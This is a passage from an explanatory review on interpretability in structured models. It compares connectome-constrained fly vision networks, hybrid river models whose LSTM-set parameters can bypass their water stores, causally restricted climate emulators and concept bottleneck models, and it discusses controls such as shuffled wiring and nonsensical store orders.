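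where eᵢ is the light signal, which only the photoreceptors receive, and f turns negative voltages into zero. Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, taken from the connectome. The sign σ is +1 if the connection excites and −1 if it inhibits. Microscopy does not show the sign, so the researchers inferred it mainly from data on which genes each cell type uses.

Training sets the remaining quantities. All neurons of one type share a time constant τ and a resting voltage V₀, and all connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse, α. If a cell of type Mi1 makes ten synapses onto one T4 cell and five onto another, the first connection is twice as strong, whatever value training gives α. This leaves 734 adjustable numbers: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages (one cell type counts as two units) and 604 strengths. A network with the same repeating columns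 but no connectome would have about three million.

The model learned from clips of the animated film *Sintel* to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of an image moves. A small decoder network converts the voltages of 34 cell types into this estimate. The decoder receives only one moment at a time, so it has to rely on the fly network to detect motion. The training used no recordings of neurons.

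### Fifty models and 26 studies

Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 models with the same wiring and task, because these constraints might not determine the parameters uniquely. They gave the models the stimuli that experimenters had shown to flies and compared the responses with the results of 26 studies. They focused on the ten models with the lowest task error.

Some cells respond more strongly when light increases (ON), others when it decreases (OFF). Experimenters had established this preference for 32 of the cell types. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the main cells that provide their input do not respond selectively to direction.

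The mechanism inside T4 also matched experiments. The subtype T4c, which responds to upward motion, receives fast excitation from the centre of its field of view and delayed inhibition from above. An edge moving up reaches the centre first, so the cell is active before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving down triggers the inhibition first, but the delay means it arrives at the same time as the excitation and cancels much of it.

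These are much stronger checks of node meaning than a plausible ranking of pathways, because the recordings could have contradicted the models. They did in one case, where the best models incorrectly predicted how Tm4 cells respond to brief flashes.

### Removing the training or parts of the wiring

To measure what training contributed, Lappalainen and colleagues gave the fly network random parameters and trained only the decoder. These networks still predicted ON and OFF preferences accurately, but they predicted direction selectivity poorly. The wiring and the signs of the connections can therefore explain the ON and OFF preferences of the 32 cell types without training the fly network on motion, but the direction selectivity of T4 and T5 also depends on training.

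The researchers also withheld parts of the connectome and let training fill them in. Predictions of ON and OFF preferences remained accurate as long as the signs were known. Knowing which individual cells connect was enough to predict that a cell is selective for direction, but predicting the right direction also required the synapse counts. Models given only which cell types connect did poorly. Much of the success with ON and OFF preferences therefore depends on the signs, which come mostly from genetic data rather than the wiring diagram.

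*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) examined the least constrained of these networks, which has 11,593 adjustable numbers. Training did not reproduce the fly's wiring. Even in a version pruned to the fly's total number of connections, the distribution of connections among cell types differed considerably from the fly's.

### Why a wiring diagram leaves several answers

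Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how much a connectome determines a network's activity when the properties of its neurons are unknown. They used one simulated network, the teacher, as a stand-in for the brain. They gave a second network, the student, the teacher's connectome but not its neurons' gains (how strongly a neuron responds to its input) or biases. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Simulating the teacher gave them the true activity of every neuron, which is rarely available in an animal.

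A circuit of two neurons is enough to show the problem. Neuron A receives a constant input of 1, and A and B excite each other through connections of strength 1. If A has gain g and B has gain h, their activities a and b follow

da/dt = −a + g(b + 1)

db/dt = −b + h·a

With g = 1 and h = 0.5, A settles at 2 and B at 1. With g = 0.5 and h = 1.5, A again settles at 2, but B settles at 3. The wiring and A's final level therefore do not determine B's final level.

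Recording A over time resolves this. When the input switches on, B is still silent, so A's activity initially rises at a rate equal to g, which is 1 in one circuit and 0.5 in the other. We can then use A's final level to work out h and the activity of B.

This works only because the wiring is known. Doubling the strength of the connection from A to B and halving that of the connection from B to A would double B's activity but leave A's unchanged at every moment. If these strengths were unknown, no recording of A could reveal B's activity.

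Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same contrast in larger networks, including models built on the connectomes of the larval fly's motor circuit and the adult fly's compass, which tracks the direction the fly is facing. Recording a small number of neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance when the connectome was known, but the predictions failed without it. The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly how many independent patterns it combines, not the number of neurons. Their theory also estimates which neurons are most worth recording. The student has an easier task than a model of a real brain, because it lacks only the teacher's parameters, while the brain model's equations may also be wrong.

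### How the task and the recordings work together

Lappalainen and colleagues used a task instead of recordings, which Beiran and Litwin-Kumar had used, and the task left some ambiguity. Their 50 models fell into three groups, in which T4c correctly preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. The average task errors were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. A model that always predicts no motion has an error of 5.77, so the difference in error between the upward and downward groups was only about 4% of the improvement the models had made by learning the task.

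The reversal comes from Mi4 and Mi9, two cell types that inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In flies, Mi4 responds to light increasing and Mi9 to light decreasing. In the models with downward-preferring T4c cells, these responses were swapped. The decoder can learn to use either version, much as the output in the chain X → M → Y could use a unit with its sign reversed.

One measurement is enough to choose between the groups. Keeping only the models whose T4c cells prefer upward motion also gives the right responses for Mi4 and Mi9. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's analysis would predict this, since the wiring spreads information from a recorded neuron to the others.

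Another simulation by Lappalainen and colleagues suggests that knowing the task and which neurons are connected may be enough to predict neurons' responses when connections are sparse. They trained artificial networks to recognise handwritten digits, then tried to recover each neuron's responses from the network's connections and the task. The median correlation between predicted and true responses was 0.85 when each network had 10% of the possible connections, but only 0.38 when it had 80%. Adding noisy measurements of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. These networks had no loops, whereas a fly's visual system does. The test also used exactly the task that had shaped the original networks, while the fly model was trained to label motion in an animated film, which is not what the fly's visual system evolved to do.

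### Individual models are less reliable than the ensemble

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, measured the preferred directions of the eight T4 and T5 subtypes in each of the 50 released models. Of the 400 directions, 190 were within 45 degrees of the direction measured in flies, compared with 100 expected by chance. The ten models with the lowest packaged error did better, with 51 out of 80. So although a unit labelled T4c has the right connections in every model, in many of them it does not respond as a T4c cell does.

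Lappalainen and colleagues suggested using task error to decide which models to trust, because models with lower error had more realistic responses (r = 0.60). Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, retrained the models under nominally identical conditions. Task performance was similar across runs, but the group of models with the lowest error did not reliably have the responses measured in flies. Neural recordings are therefore a safer basis than task error for choosing among models.

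Dhawan also silenced the output of all T4 and T5 cells, which badly disrupted motion estimates in 40 of the 50 models but left them nearly unchanged in two. The decoder reads these cells directly, so some of the disruption may come from removing its inputs. When Dhawan kept only the cell types in the textbook motion pathways, just four models preserved their own direction tuning in at least six of the eight subtypes, so most models depended on cells outside those pathways.

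The measured importance of a connection also depends on the intervention used. Dhawan intervened on each of the 604 types of connection and compared the effects with importance scores calculated from gradients. Scores designed to predict the effect of deleting a connection had a correlation of only 0.126 with the effect of replacing its signal with an average from other clips. Scores designed to predict the effect of replacement had a correlation of 0.872 with it. Neither intervention is correct in general, so a ranking of connections should be reported with the intervention it describes.

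The models also failed to reproduce an illusion in which flies turn in response to certain stationary patterns of light and dark, as if the patterns were moving. For each of the two versions of the pattern, only 3 of the 50 models responded like the fly, and none did so for both. The training task may be responsible, since it penalises models for signalling motion in a still image, though Dhawan did not test this. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) raises the related concern that parameters inferred from one task may need refitting for another.

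New recordings have shown limits to connectome-based predictions more generally. *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* compared such predictions with the visual responses of 43 fly cell types. The predictions were accurate for some properties, such as the pattern orientation a cell responds to most strongly, but surprisingly poor for others, including the size of the area a cell responds to.

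Training on real interventions can also match a model's units to neuron types without a connectome. *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour* describes a model of male courtship trained on behavioural data, including the behaviour of flies with different neuron types silenced. Each unit learned to represent one neuron type. The model's predictions largely matched later recordings from five types, although it had never received neural data.

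### Shuffled connectomes

*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) tests whether a different wiring with equally many connections would work as well as the fly's, the same question that was tested with randomised pathways in the cancer models. Dhiman trained Lappalainen's network and a randomly wired version to recognise the direction of a moving edge. When both started from parameters already trained on the real connectome, the error after five training steps was 0.514 with the real wiring and 0.698 with the random wiring. When both started from the same random parameters, the advantage disappeared.

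This exposes a bias in the first comparison but does not show that the wiring is unimportant. Dhiman trained for at most ten steps, whereas the original models needed about 250,000. If the error is averaged over the two coordinates of the direction, as is usual, always answering zero would give an error of 0.5, so none of the networks had learned much. Dhiman also used a stricter control that preserves how many connections each neuron sends and receives. It was made by swapping the endpoints of 250,000 pairs of connections, which left at least two thirds of the 1.5 million connections unchanged.

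*When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) measured the bias with a control whose correct result was known. Liu rotated the position of every connection by 180 degrees, so that input from the column above comes from the column below. With the same parameters, this rotated network processes a video as the original would process the same video turned upside down. With a suitable decoder, it is therefore almost as accurate as the real one, with an error of 5.36 against 5.25. A second control shuffled the positions of the synapses within each pair of cell types, which destroys the spatial pattern a motion detector needs.

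| Wiring | Parameters from the real network | After 2,000 more steps | After 20,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.25 | 5.26 | 5.33 |
| Mirrored | 7.01 | 5.71 | 5.60 |
| Shuffled positions | 5.74 | 5.50 | 5.47 |

The mirrored network came last throughout, although a good solution for it exists. Starting from parameters fitted to the real wiring therefore puts other wirings at a disadvantage even when they are no worse, and 20,000 steps of retraining did not remove that disadvantage. A fair test would train each wiring from scratch for as long as the original. Neither Dhiman nor Liu did this, and both compared only task performance and activity levels. Measuring the direction preferences of T4 and T5 in fully trained shuffled networks would show how much the real wiring contributes to the meaning of the named units.

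Comparing wirings can still mislead when each has its own parameters, if those parameters are unrealistic. Liu modelled the mushroom body, where flies learn which odours predict reward or punishment, and shuffled the connections from its odour-coding cells to its output neurons. Memory accuracy was 0.09 higher with the real wiring than with the shuffled wiring when Liu tuned each separately, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only parameters consistent with what is known about how easily one cell subtype becomes active. At the activity levels that imaging implies, the model with the real wiring learned the task in only 1 of 120 settings. Liu reasonably attributes this to a fault in the model, since real flies do learn odours. In contrast, keeping the dopamine signals for reward and punishment separate improved memory however Liu chose the parameters.

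### The compass and the whole brain

The fly's compass gives the clearest evidence that specific wiring matters. Its neurons form a ring, and a bump of activity on the ring marks the fly's heading. In Liu's model, the real circuit kept the bump going in darkness under 42% of 400 parameter settings, and circuits with fully rewired connections never did. Liu varied only six parameters, each shared by many neurons.

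Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, trained compass networks with adjustable gains for each neuron or cell type, and got a different result. In a pilot, networks with 70% of their connections moved remembered a heading over 40 time steps as well as networks with the real wiring. But a statistical test found a ring in the activity of all four successfully trained networks with real wiring, and in none of the 12 shuffled ones. In this small sample, training corrected the output of the wrongly wired networks without restoring the fly's internal organisation.

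Researchers have extended connectome models to whole brains. *ApproxBrain* (2026) cites one that was fitted to brain-wide recordings and used to identify which neurons and synapses sustain spontaneous activity. Controls with shuffled wiring are common at this scale too, but Liu notes that one model of the brain and nerve cord kept its published parameters for both the real and the shuffled network. This could introduce the same bias found in the visual system model.

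*A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) avoids that problem by fitting nothing. It runs the complete connectome of a fly larva as a fixed set of equations and compares it with random wirings that have the same connection strengths and the same number of connections per neuron. Almost all the random wirings reproduced the overall strength and dimensionality of the response, but none reproduced where an input travels or which neurons dominate the main patterns of activity.

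## River and climate models built around physical processes

The fly model takes its connections from a connectome and learns their strengths in training. Hybrid river models start from a stronger prior, because their designers also write the equations for how water moves from one part of the model to the next. A neural network then adjusts the numbers in those equations, often every day. Hydrologists have tested how much of the prior remains after these adjustments, and in one test they deliberately put a model's parts in the wrong order.

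### A chain of water stores

Hydrologists have long modelled a catchment, the area of land that drains to one point on a river, as a set of connected stores. Rain fills the soil, the soil drains to groundwater, and both feed the river. *Scientific machine learning in Hydrology* (2025) counts interpretability and low data requirements among the strengths of such models, and their fixed, hand-made structure among the weaknesses. *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems* (2023) points out that these models track the water but leave out the physical gradients that drive its flow.

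For one store over one day, the water balance is

S_new = S + P − E − Q,  with Q = S / k

where S is the stored water, P the rain, E the evaporation and Q the outflow, all in millimetres of depth over the catchment. The parameter k sets how slowly the store drains. If S = 100, P = 10, E = 2 and k = 20, the outflow is 100/20 = 5 and the store ends the day with 100 + 10 − 2 − 5 = 103. Water cannot appear or vanish, much as energy cannot in a Hamiltonian network, which has that law built in. A full model links several stores, so that the outflow of one becomes the inflow of the next.

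In a traditional model, k and the other parameters stay constant, and hydrologists tune them for each river. In a hybrid model, they come from an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the weather day by day, keeps a memory in a list of numbers called hidden states, and outputs a value for every parameter each day. The store equations use these values to calculate the river's flow. Training compares this flow with measurements and passes the error back through the equations to the LSTM, which is why hydrologists call such models differentiable. In *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models with physical outputs*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022) built a model of this kind that was nearly as accurate as the best purely data-driven ones. They also warned, as later papers recount, that daily parameters might turn the stores into little more than a variant of the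 LSTM.

### Sensible, minimal and nonsensical stores

Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) tested that warning on 669 British catchments in *To bucket or not to bucket*. They compared a plain LSTM, which predicts river flow directly, with three hybrids. The sensible hybrid has five water stores: snow, soil, and three that drain to the river at fast, medium and slow rates. The minimal hybrid has a single store. In the nonsensical hybrid, water enters the slow groundwater store, then the medium one, then the soil, and only the soil feeds the river.

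The scores below are Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies, which are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than always predicting the river's average flow. The last column gives the correlation between the model's soil water and an outside estimate. All figures are medians over the catchments.

| Structure | Flow, constant parameters | Flow, parameters from LSTM | Soil water, parameters from LSTM |
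|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible stores | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single store | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Nonsensical stores | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Plain LSTM, no stores | – | 0.87 | 0.90 (with a probe) |

With constant parameters, the sensible structure scored 0.25 higher than the nonsensical one. With the LSTM, the difference fell to 0.04, and the single store scored slightly higher than the sensible structure. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore advise against using the accuracy of such hybrids to decide which store structure is right.

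The nonsensical model is the closest this field has to a reversed-order control, and the remaining gap of 0.04 suggests that order still matters a little. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the nonsensical model also lacks the fast store and puts its stores in a single line, whereas the sensible one lets water reach the river by several routes. Training also pushed the drainage times of the nonsensical model's first two stores down to their permitted minimum, so wider limits might have closed more of the gap.

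A single store can do so well because the LSTM can set k anywhere from 1 to 500. A store that holds 100 mm can therefore release between 0.2 and 100 mm on a given day. The equation still limits the total release to the water that has entered the store.

That limit makes predictions worse when the weather data are wrong. If the records miss a fifth of the rain, a plain LSTM can learn to correct for it, but the stores cannot create the missing water. The sensible hybrid scored below zero in 44 catchments and the plain LSTM in only 3. Of those 44, 37 were also the worst catchments for the sensible stores with constant parameters, which suggests that the inputs were faulty.

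### Why the soil water looks right in every model

Unlike a plain LSTM, a hybrid model has a unit that should equal the water in the soil, although training uses no soil data. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared this store with ERA5-Land, a dataset that reconstructs past soil water by simulation. The hybrid with sensible stores had a correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land, the same as those stores with constant parameters. The two versions' soil stores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other, so the LSTM had not distorted the store much. The researchers conclude that a well-designed structure keeps some of its interpretability.

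The nonsensical hybrid weakens that evidence, because its soil store scored 0.85. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues explain that soil water depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which every model receives as input. The water balance adds to this. Rearranged, it gives

S_new − S = P − E − Q

If a model with a single store has the right rain, evaporation and river flow, the daily change in its store must also be right, whatever the store is called. If the model has several stores, the daily change in their total must be right.

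The amount of water in the store can still be badly wrong. Suppose one model holds 100 mm with k = 20 and another holds 200 mm with k = 40. Both release 5 mm. After the day described above, they hold 103 and 203 mm. If the LSTM keeps adjusting k, they can stay exactly 100 mm apart for years while predicting the same flow, and the correlation between their stored amounts is 1. The comparison with ERA5-Land used correlations of rescaled values, so it could not detect such a difference. With several stores, the balance also does not determine how the total is divided among them. In the chain X → M → Y, the fixed equation Y = 2M forced the unit to store the true M, but a network that could change the 2 from day to day would remove that guarantee.

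A plain LSTM can also supply estimates of soil water. Lees and colleagues had earlier trained a probe to extract them from the LSTM's internal memory, reaching a median correlation of 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, the probe needs some soil data for training, but a simple linear probe needs only a few examples.

### Measuring compensation with entropy

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, looked for compensation inside the LSTM itself. If the stores describe the catchment well, the LSTM can leave their parameters almost constant. If the stores are wrong, it has to keep changing them. They measured this activity by its entropy,

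H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

where p(x) describes how often a quantity takes each value. A quantity spread evenly over a range of width w has entropy ln w, which is 0 for a width of 1 and −2.3 for a width of 0.1. More negative values therefore mean less activity.

The first test of the idea used artificial rivers. Their flow was calculated from real weather with a single store, whose outflow Q depended on the stored water S as Q = S^β / k, with β = 1.2 and k = 24. Hybrids with correct and incorrect stores were then trained on this flow. When the store was correct, the LSTM recovered the true values of β and k and hardly changed them. When the store was linear, with Q = S / k, the LSTM raised k at low flow and lowered it at high flow.

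The linear store gives the same flow as the true one if k = 24 / S^0.2, which is about 9.6 when S = 100 and 15.1 when S = 10. A hybrid with the wrong equation can therefore predict the flow correctly by varying k with S. All the hybrids predicted the artificial rivers almost perfectly, so comparing their accuracy could not show which of them had the wrong equation.

Measuring the entropy of the parameters made models with more parameters look better than they were, because an extra parameter that stays nearly constant lowers the combined entropy. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues switched to the LSTM's hidden states, whose number is the same in every model. This also let them compare the hybrids with a plain LSTM. On the artificial rivers, the hybrid with the correct store now had the lowest entropy, and those with incorrect stores had higher entropy than the plain LSTM.

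On 671 real British catchments, the plain LSTM had the lowest median entropy, at −151.2. The nonsensical hybrid followed at −128.2, then the sensible one at −113.1 and the single store at −111.0. The plain LSTM had the lowest entropy in 91% of the catchments, and the sensible hybrid in only eight. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues conclude that the stores usually made prediction harder and that the LSTM worked around them.

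One catchment shows how. In the nonsensical hybrid, the outflow from the soil store is

outflow = inflow × (S / S_max)^β

and any water above S_max leaves at once. If S = 80, S_max = 100 and β = 2, then 64% of the incoming water passes through. If the LSTM lowers S_max to 80, all of it does. In this catchment S_max followed S closely, so the soil store stored almost none of the new water. The LSTM also kept the groundwater store nearly level, which took it out of use. Three stores in an absurd order had become roughly one store with a delay.

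The sensible hybrid also changed in the same catchment. It stopped using its slow groundwater store and sent most of the water through the fast one. Its predicted flow looked much like that of the sensible stores with constant parameters, so the predictions alone would not have revealed the change. A hydrologist would be wrong to interpret the slow store as the catchment's groundwater, because the model no longer used it.

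### What entropy can and cannot detect

The nonsensical structure had lower entropy than the sensible one because the LSTM could reshape it more easily. Low entropy can therefore mean either that the stores are right or that the LSTM can easily bypass them. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues say the only way to tell which is to inspect the parameters and stores.

High entropy is also ambiguous. In one experiment, they let the LSTM vary only β in the sensible model and held the other seven parameters constant. The LSTM had less power to override the stores, yet its entropy was higher than when it controlled all eight parameters. Entropy therefore measures how active the LSTM is, not how far the stores have lost their meaning. They also acknowledge that the comparison across catchments is fairest between models that predict equally well, which these models did not do on the real rivers.

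Blougouras and Jiang (2025), who refereed the paper, objected that Álvarez Chaves and colleagues ask whether the stores help the LSTM, when designers of these hybrids usually want the LSTM to help the stores. By that standard the hybrid succeeds, since the sensible stores improved from 0.76 to 0.84. They also argued that physical constraints can be valuable even without better flow predictions, because they give estimates of soil water and evaporation. This is a fair defence of the hybrids' purpose, but it makes what the stores represent more important.

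### The reply from differentiable modelling

Builders of differentiable models can restrict what the network can change. Feng and colleagues tried both constant and daily parameters. According to Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, Feng's model ran 16 sets of stores side by side and kept the drainage parameters constant over time. Its flexibility then comes from the many stores instead of from daily changes in their behaviour. Constant drainage also rules out the changes in drainage that kept two stores 100 mm apart. However, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that a model with enough stores becomes similar to an LSTM anyway, because each memory cell in an LSTM also fills and empties like a bucket.

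The main argument for these models is that they can predict things they weren't trained on. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues report that the model of Feng and colleagues agreed well with independent estimates of evaporation and of the share of river flow that comes from groundwater. Later versions proved suitable for rivers without flow measurements (2023) and produced evaporation estimates that correlated with satellite data worldwide (2024). In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used a different set of stores and reported good correlations with unmeasured variables from ERA5-Land.

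Part of this success follows from conserving water. If 1,000 mm of rain falls in an average year and 600 mm leaves by the river, any model that conserves water and matches the river flow must put evaporation at about 400 mm, even if its structure is nonsensical. Getting this estimate without evaporation data is an advantage over a plain LSTM, but it supports the conservation law, not the names given to the individual stores. The share of flow from groundwater is a better test of the names because the overall balance does not determine it. Running the nonsensical structure through the same tests would show how much the sensible order contributes.

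Structure might also help models predict floods larger than any in their training data. Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, found that hybrids and LSTMs performed similarly in most cases, but the hybrids had slightly lower errors in the most extreme cases and could produce higher peak flows.

Process-based models may also be closing the accuracy gap without daily adjustments by a network. *From hydrological laws to catchment models* (2026) presents one that matches deep-learning accuracy on three continents. If equations can match deep learning by themselves, there is less reason to let an LSTM override them.

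*Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (2026) built both traditional store models and more flexible networks from the same water-conserving units, then selected the best design of each type for each of 513 catchments. The two selections had the same number of stores, one or two, in 386 catchments, but the same specific design in only 173. Flow data seem to show fairly reliably how many stores a catchment needs, but much less reliably how to connect them. A model with five named stores therefore depends heavily on the hydrologist's judgement.

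*HydroTuring* (2026) offers 37 standard tests of whether hydrological models conserve mass, energy and momentum. They can identify a model that predicts well but breaks physical laws. They are less suited to checking whether the parts of a model represent what their names suggest, since the nonsensical model also conserves water.

### Climate networks that see only selected causes

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns too wide to represent individual storm clouds. Running a small storm model inside every column is accurate but takes a great deal of computation. Researchers therefore train neural networks to imitate the storm model, though nobody wires these networks as a chain of processes. *Causally-informed Deep Learning to Improve Climate Models and Projections* (Iglesias-Suarez, Gentine and colleagues, 2023) restricts what each network receives as input.

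The simulated planet is covered by ocean. The 94 possible inputs are temperature, humidity and north–south wind at 30 heights, plus four quantities such as incoming sunlight. The 65 outputs include heating and moistening at each height, and surface rainfall. A separate network predicts each output. The direction of cause and effect is certain because the storm model calculates the outputs from the inputs. The links between specific inputs and outputs had to be inferred from the data, so the causal prior is partly learned.

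The selection starts with all 94 inputs and removes any that add nothing once the strongest others are known. Suppose rainfall has a correlation of 0.6 with humidity high in the atmosphere and 0.75 with humidity near the surface, and the two humidities have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. The link through near-surface humidity accounts for 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is the whole correlation between upper humidity and rainfall, so the procedure drops upper humidity.

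Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues ran this test in each of 8,192 columns and kept the inputs that passed in enough of them. To set the cutoff, they trained 20 networks per output with different thresholds and chose the one with the lowest prediction error. On average, 48 of the 94 inputs remained. Treating these inputs as causes assumes that the data include every common cause, but ozone and cloud water were missing.

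On held-out data from the same climate, the restricted networks were about as accurate as networks with all 94 inputs. A stricter selection that left an average of 36 inputs did about as well. Networks with the same number of inputs, chosen at random or by simple correlation, were worse at predicting heating and moistening.

Random selection is a useful control but a weak one, because it leaves out any given input about 60% of the time, including the temperature at the height whose heating the network has to predict. Lasso, a standard statistical method for discarding inputs, is a stronger baseline. Networks with inputs chosen by Lasso were generally about as accurate as the unrestricted ones, although Lasso kept some implausible links between the stratosphere and the air near the surface.

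The larger difference appeared when the networks replaced the storm model inside a running climate simulation. With the selected inputs, the simulation reproduced the original climate well, including its single band of tropical rain. With all inputs, the tropics were too cold and the rain split into two bands. However, networks with the stricter selection produced similar faults, and an earlier unrestricted network by Rasp and colleagues (2018) produced none of them. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that training many unrestricted networks could probably produce another good one. Running the climate simulation with several retrained versions of each design would show whether the selected inputs make a good simulation more likely or this result was chance.

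The selection did not guarantee stability either. The main simulations all ran for a year without drifting, including the one with unrestricted networks. Several simulations with other selection thresholds became unstable, as did some that used the best selection with smaller networks. Using 65 separate networks also made the simulation about as slow as the original storm model, which removes the practical benefit until someone finds a faster version.

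In simulations with the sea 4 °C warmer or colder, the procedure chose nearly the same inputs. But the networks predicted poorly in the warmer climate, and those restricted to the chosen inputs were not substantially better. A causal model should transfer well to a new climate because physical mechanisms stay the same, but the restricted networks also had no training data for the higher temperatures.

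Beucler, a co-author of the study, reported a more hopeful result in a slide presentation, where a network with 14 selected inputs performed better under warming, though the example covered only heating in the middle of the atmosphere. Beucler's preferred remedy also rescales the inputs physically, so that their values stay in a familiar range as the climate warms. The search for physically consistent networks continues in a later paper from the same line of work, *Towards Physically Consistent Deep Learning For Climate Model Parameterizations* (2024).

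Restricting the networks to selected inputs made their explanations tidier. Iglesias-Suarez and colleagues calculated SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the inputs. The unrestricted networks linked heating near the surface to temperatures throughout the atmosphere in no clear pattern. The restricted networks lacked most of these links, and their remaining inputs had higher importance. Both changes are largely due to the design, because a network cannot use an input it never receives, and the remaining inputs have to account for the whole prediction. To test whether the remaining scores are more faithful, a researcher could change one input at a time in the storm model and check which network's scores better match the effects.

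## Networks that predict through named concepts

Hybrid river models are trained only on river flow, so the amount of water in their soil store is never checked during training. A concept bottleneck model is also trained on labels for its intermediate quantities, which should make its named units represent the quantities they are named after. Researchers can change the labels and the connections between units separately to compare how much each contributes.

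### From an image to concepts to an answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts:

ĉ = g(x),  ŷ = f(ĉ)

The function g turns an image x into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and f predicts the answer from those scores alone. For knee x-rays, the concepts include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis. To convert an ordinary network, the designer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and adds the concept errors to the training objective:

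total error = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

This is joint training, and λ sets the weight of the concept loss. Koh and colleagues also trained g on the concepts alone and then trained f using either g's predictions (sequential training) or the true concepts (independent training) as input.

On about 36,000 knee x-rays with ten concepts, the joint model's typical error was 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3, against 0.441 for an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts, such as wing colour, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the ordinary network 17.5%. The bottleneck thus reduced accuracy slightly on the birds and not at all on the knees. The joint model also predicted the concepts more accurately than a linear probe on the ordinary network did, with an error of 3% instead of 9% on the bird concepts.

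A user can correct a concept score and see how the prediction changes. When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten knee concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They stress that this is an intervention on the model, not on the patient. If swelling usually accompanies arthritis, correcting the swelling score can improve the prediction even though swelling does not cause the arthritis. An ordinary concept bottleneck therefore does not need to follow the causal order of its subject.

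### Arranging the concepts in a causal graph

An ordinary bottleneck connects every concept directly to the answer but doesn't connect the concepts to each other. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice and colleagues point out that if a model links both smoking and coughing directly to lung cancer, a reader might wrongly conclude that coughing less would lower the risk. Two designs from 2025 connect the concepts in a graph instead.

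In *Causal Concept Graph Models*, Dominici, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) have the network learn the graph during training. The network computes each concept twice, once from the image and once from the image-based estimates of the other concepts. Training adjusts the strength of every possible link between concepts, drops weak links and penalises loops. While the network learns these links, it receives the true labels in place of its own estimates, which is meant to reduce leakage. After training, it calculates the concepts in the order set by the graph. In another version, a causal discovery algorithm builds the graph beforehand by inferring arrows from statistical patterns in the labels.

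De Felice and colleagues also start with causal discovery, but data alone often can't determine which way an arrow points. For each undecided link, they give a language model relevant documents, ask it ten times whether one concept causes the other, and keep the most common answer. On a benchmark network of 11 signalling molecules with 17 true arrows, causal discovery alone made 17 mistakes, the language model with documents but without causal discovery made 12, and the combination made 7.

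Both designs need a label for every concept in every training example. If people have not labeled the examples, a language model can generate the concepts and a network trained on images and text can label them. A design trained on these automatic labels learns their errors as part of the concepts.

Dominici and colleagues do not claim that their learned graphs describe the world. They built one dataset of simple shapes so that a heart on the right is large and a heart at the top is red. The learned graph got one of these relationships backwards, predicting shape from size. The model using it still predicted 99.44% of labels correctly, against 99.40% for the version with the correct graph. They also note that retraining on the same data can produce a different graph. In their view, a model's reasoning can be transparent without matching the causal structure of its subject. A biologist or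 doctor therefore cannot treat the learned arrows as causal discoveries.

### How a correction spreads

Suppose a model contains the chain smoking → bronchitis → breathlessness, with weights of 0.8 and 0.5, and wrongly scores smoking at 0. If we ignore the functions that keep scores in range, correcting smoking to 1 raises the bronchitis score by 0.8 and the breathlessness score by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. In an ordinary bottleneck, the bronchitis score would stay the same until the user corrected it too. Correcting bronchitis leaves the smoking score unchanged in both designs.

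Dominici and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities, which they first distorted to make the models err more often. After seven corrections, the graph model's accuracy on the uncorrected labels rose by about 15 percentage points. Ordinary bottlenecks needed corrections to all the concepts for a similar gain. Without corrections, the graph model was right on 78.2% of labels in undistorted photographs, slightly less than the ordinary bottleneck's 79.0%.

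The comparison favours the graph model in two ways. It counts improvements in concepts other than the one corrected, which a correction cannot produce in an ordinary bottleneck. The researchers also corrected the concepts with the most descendants first in the graph model, but the worst-predicted concepts first in the other models. The graph model's advantage is still useful to someone who has to make the corrections, but its size depends on these choices.

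### Influence that bypasses the concepts

In the model of De Felice and colleagues, each concept that has causes in the graph is a weighted sum of them:

Vᵢ = Σⱼ θᵢⱼ(x) · Vⱼ

Another network calculates new weights θ for each input x, so a concept's score can change even when the scores of its causes stay the same. If smoking is the only cause of bronchitis and the smoking score is 0.5, a weight of 1.8 gives a bronchitis score of 0.9, and a weight of 0.2 gives 0.1. The LSTM in a hybrid river model adjusts the model's stores in much the same way, with the same risk.

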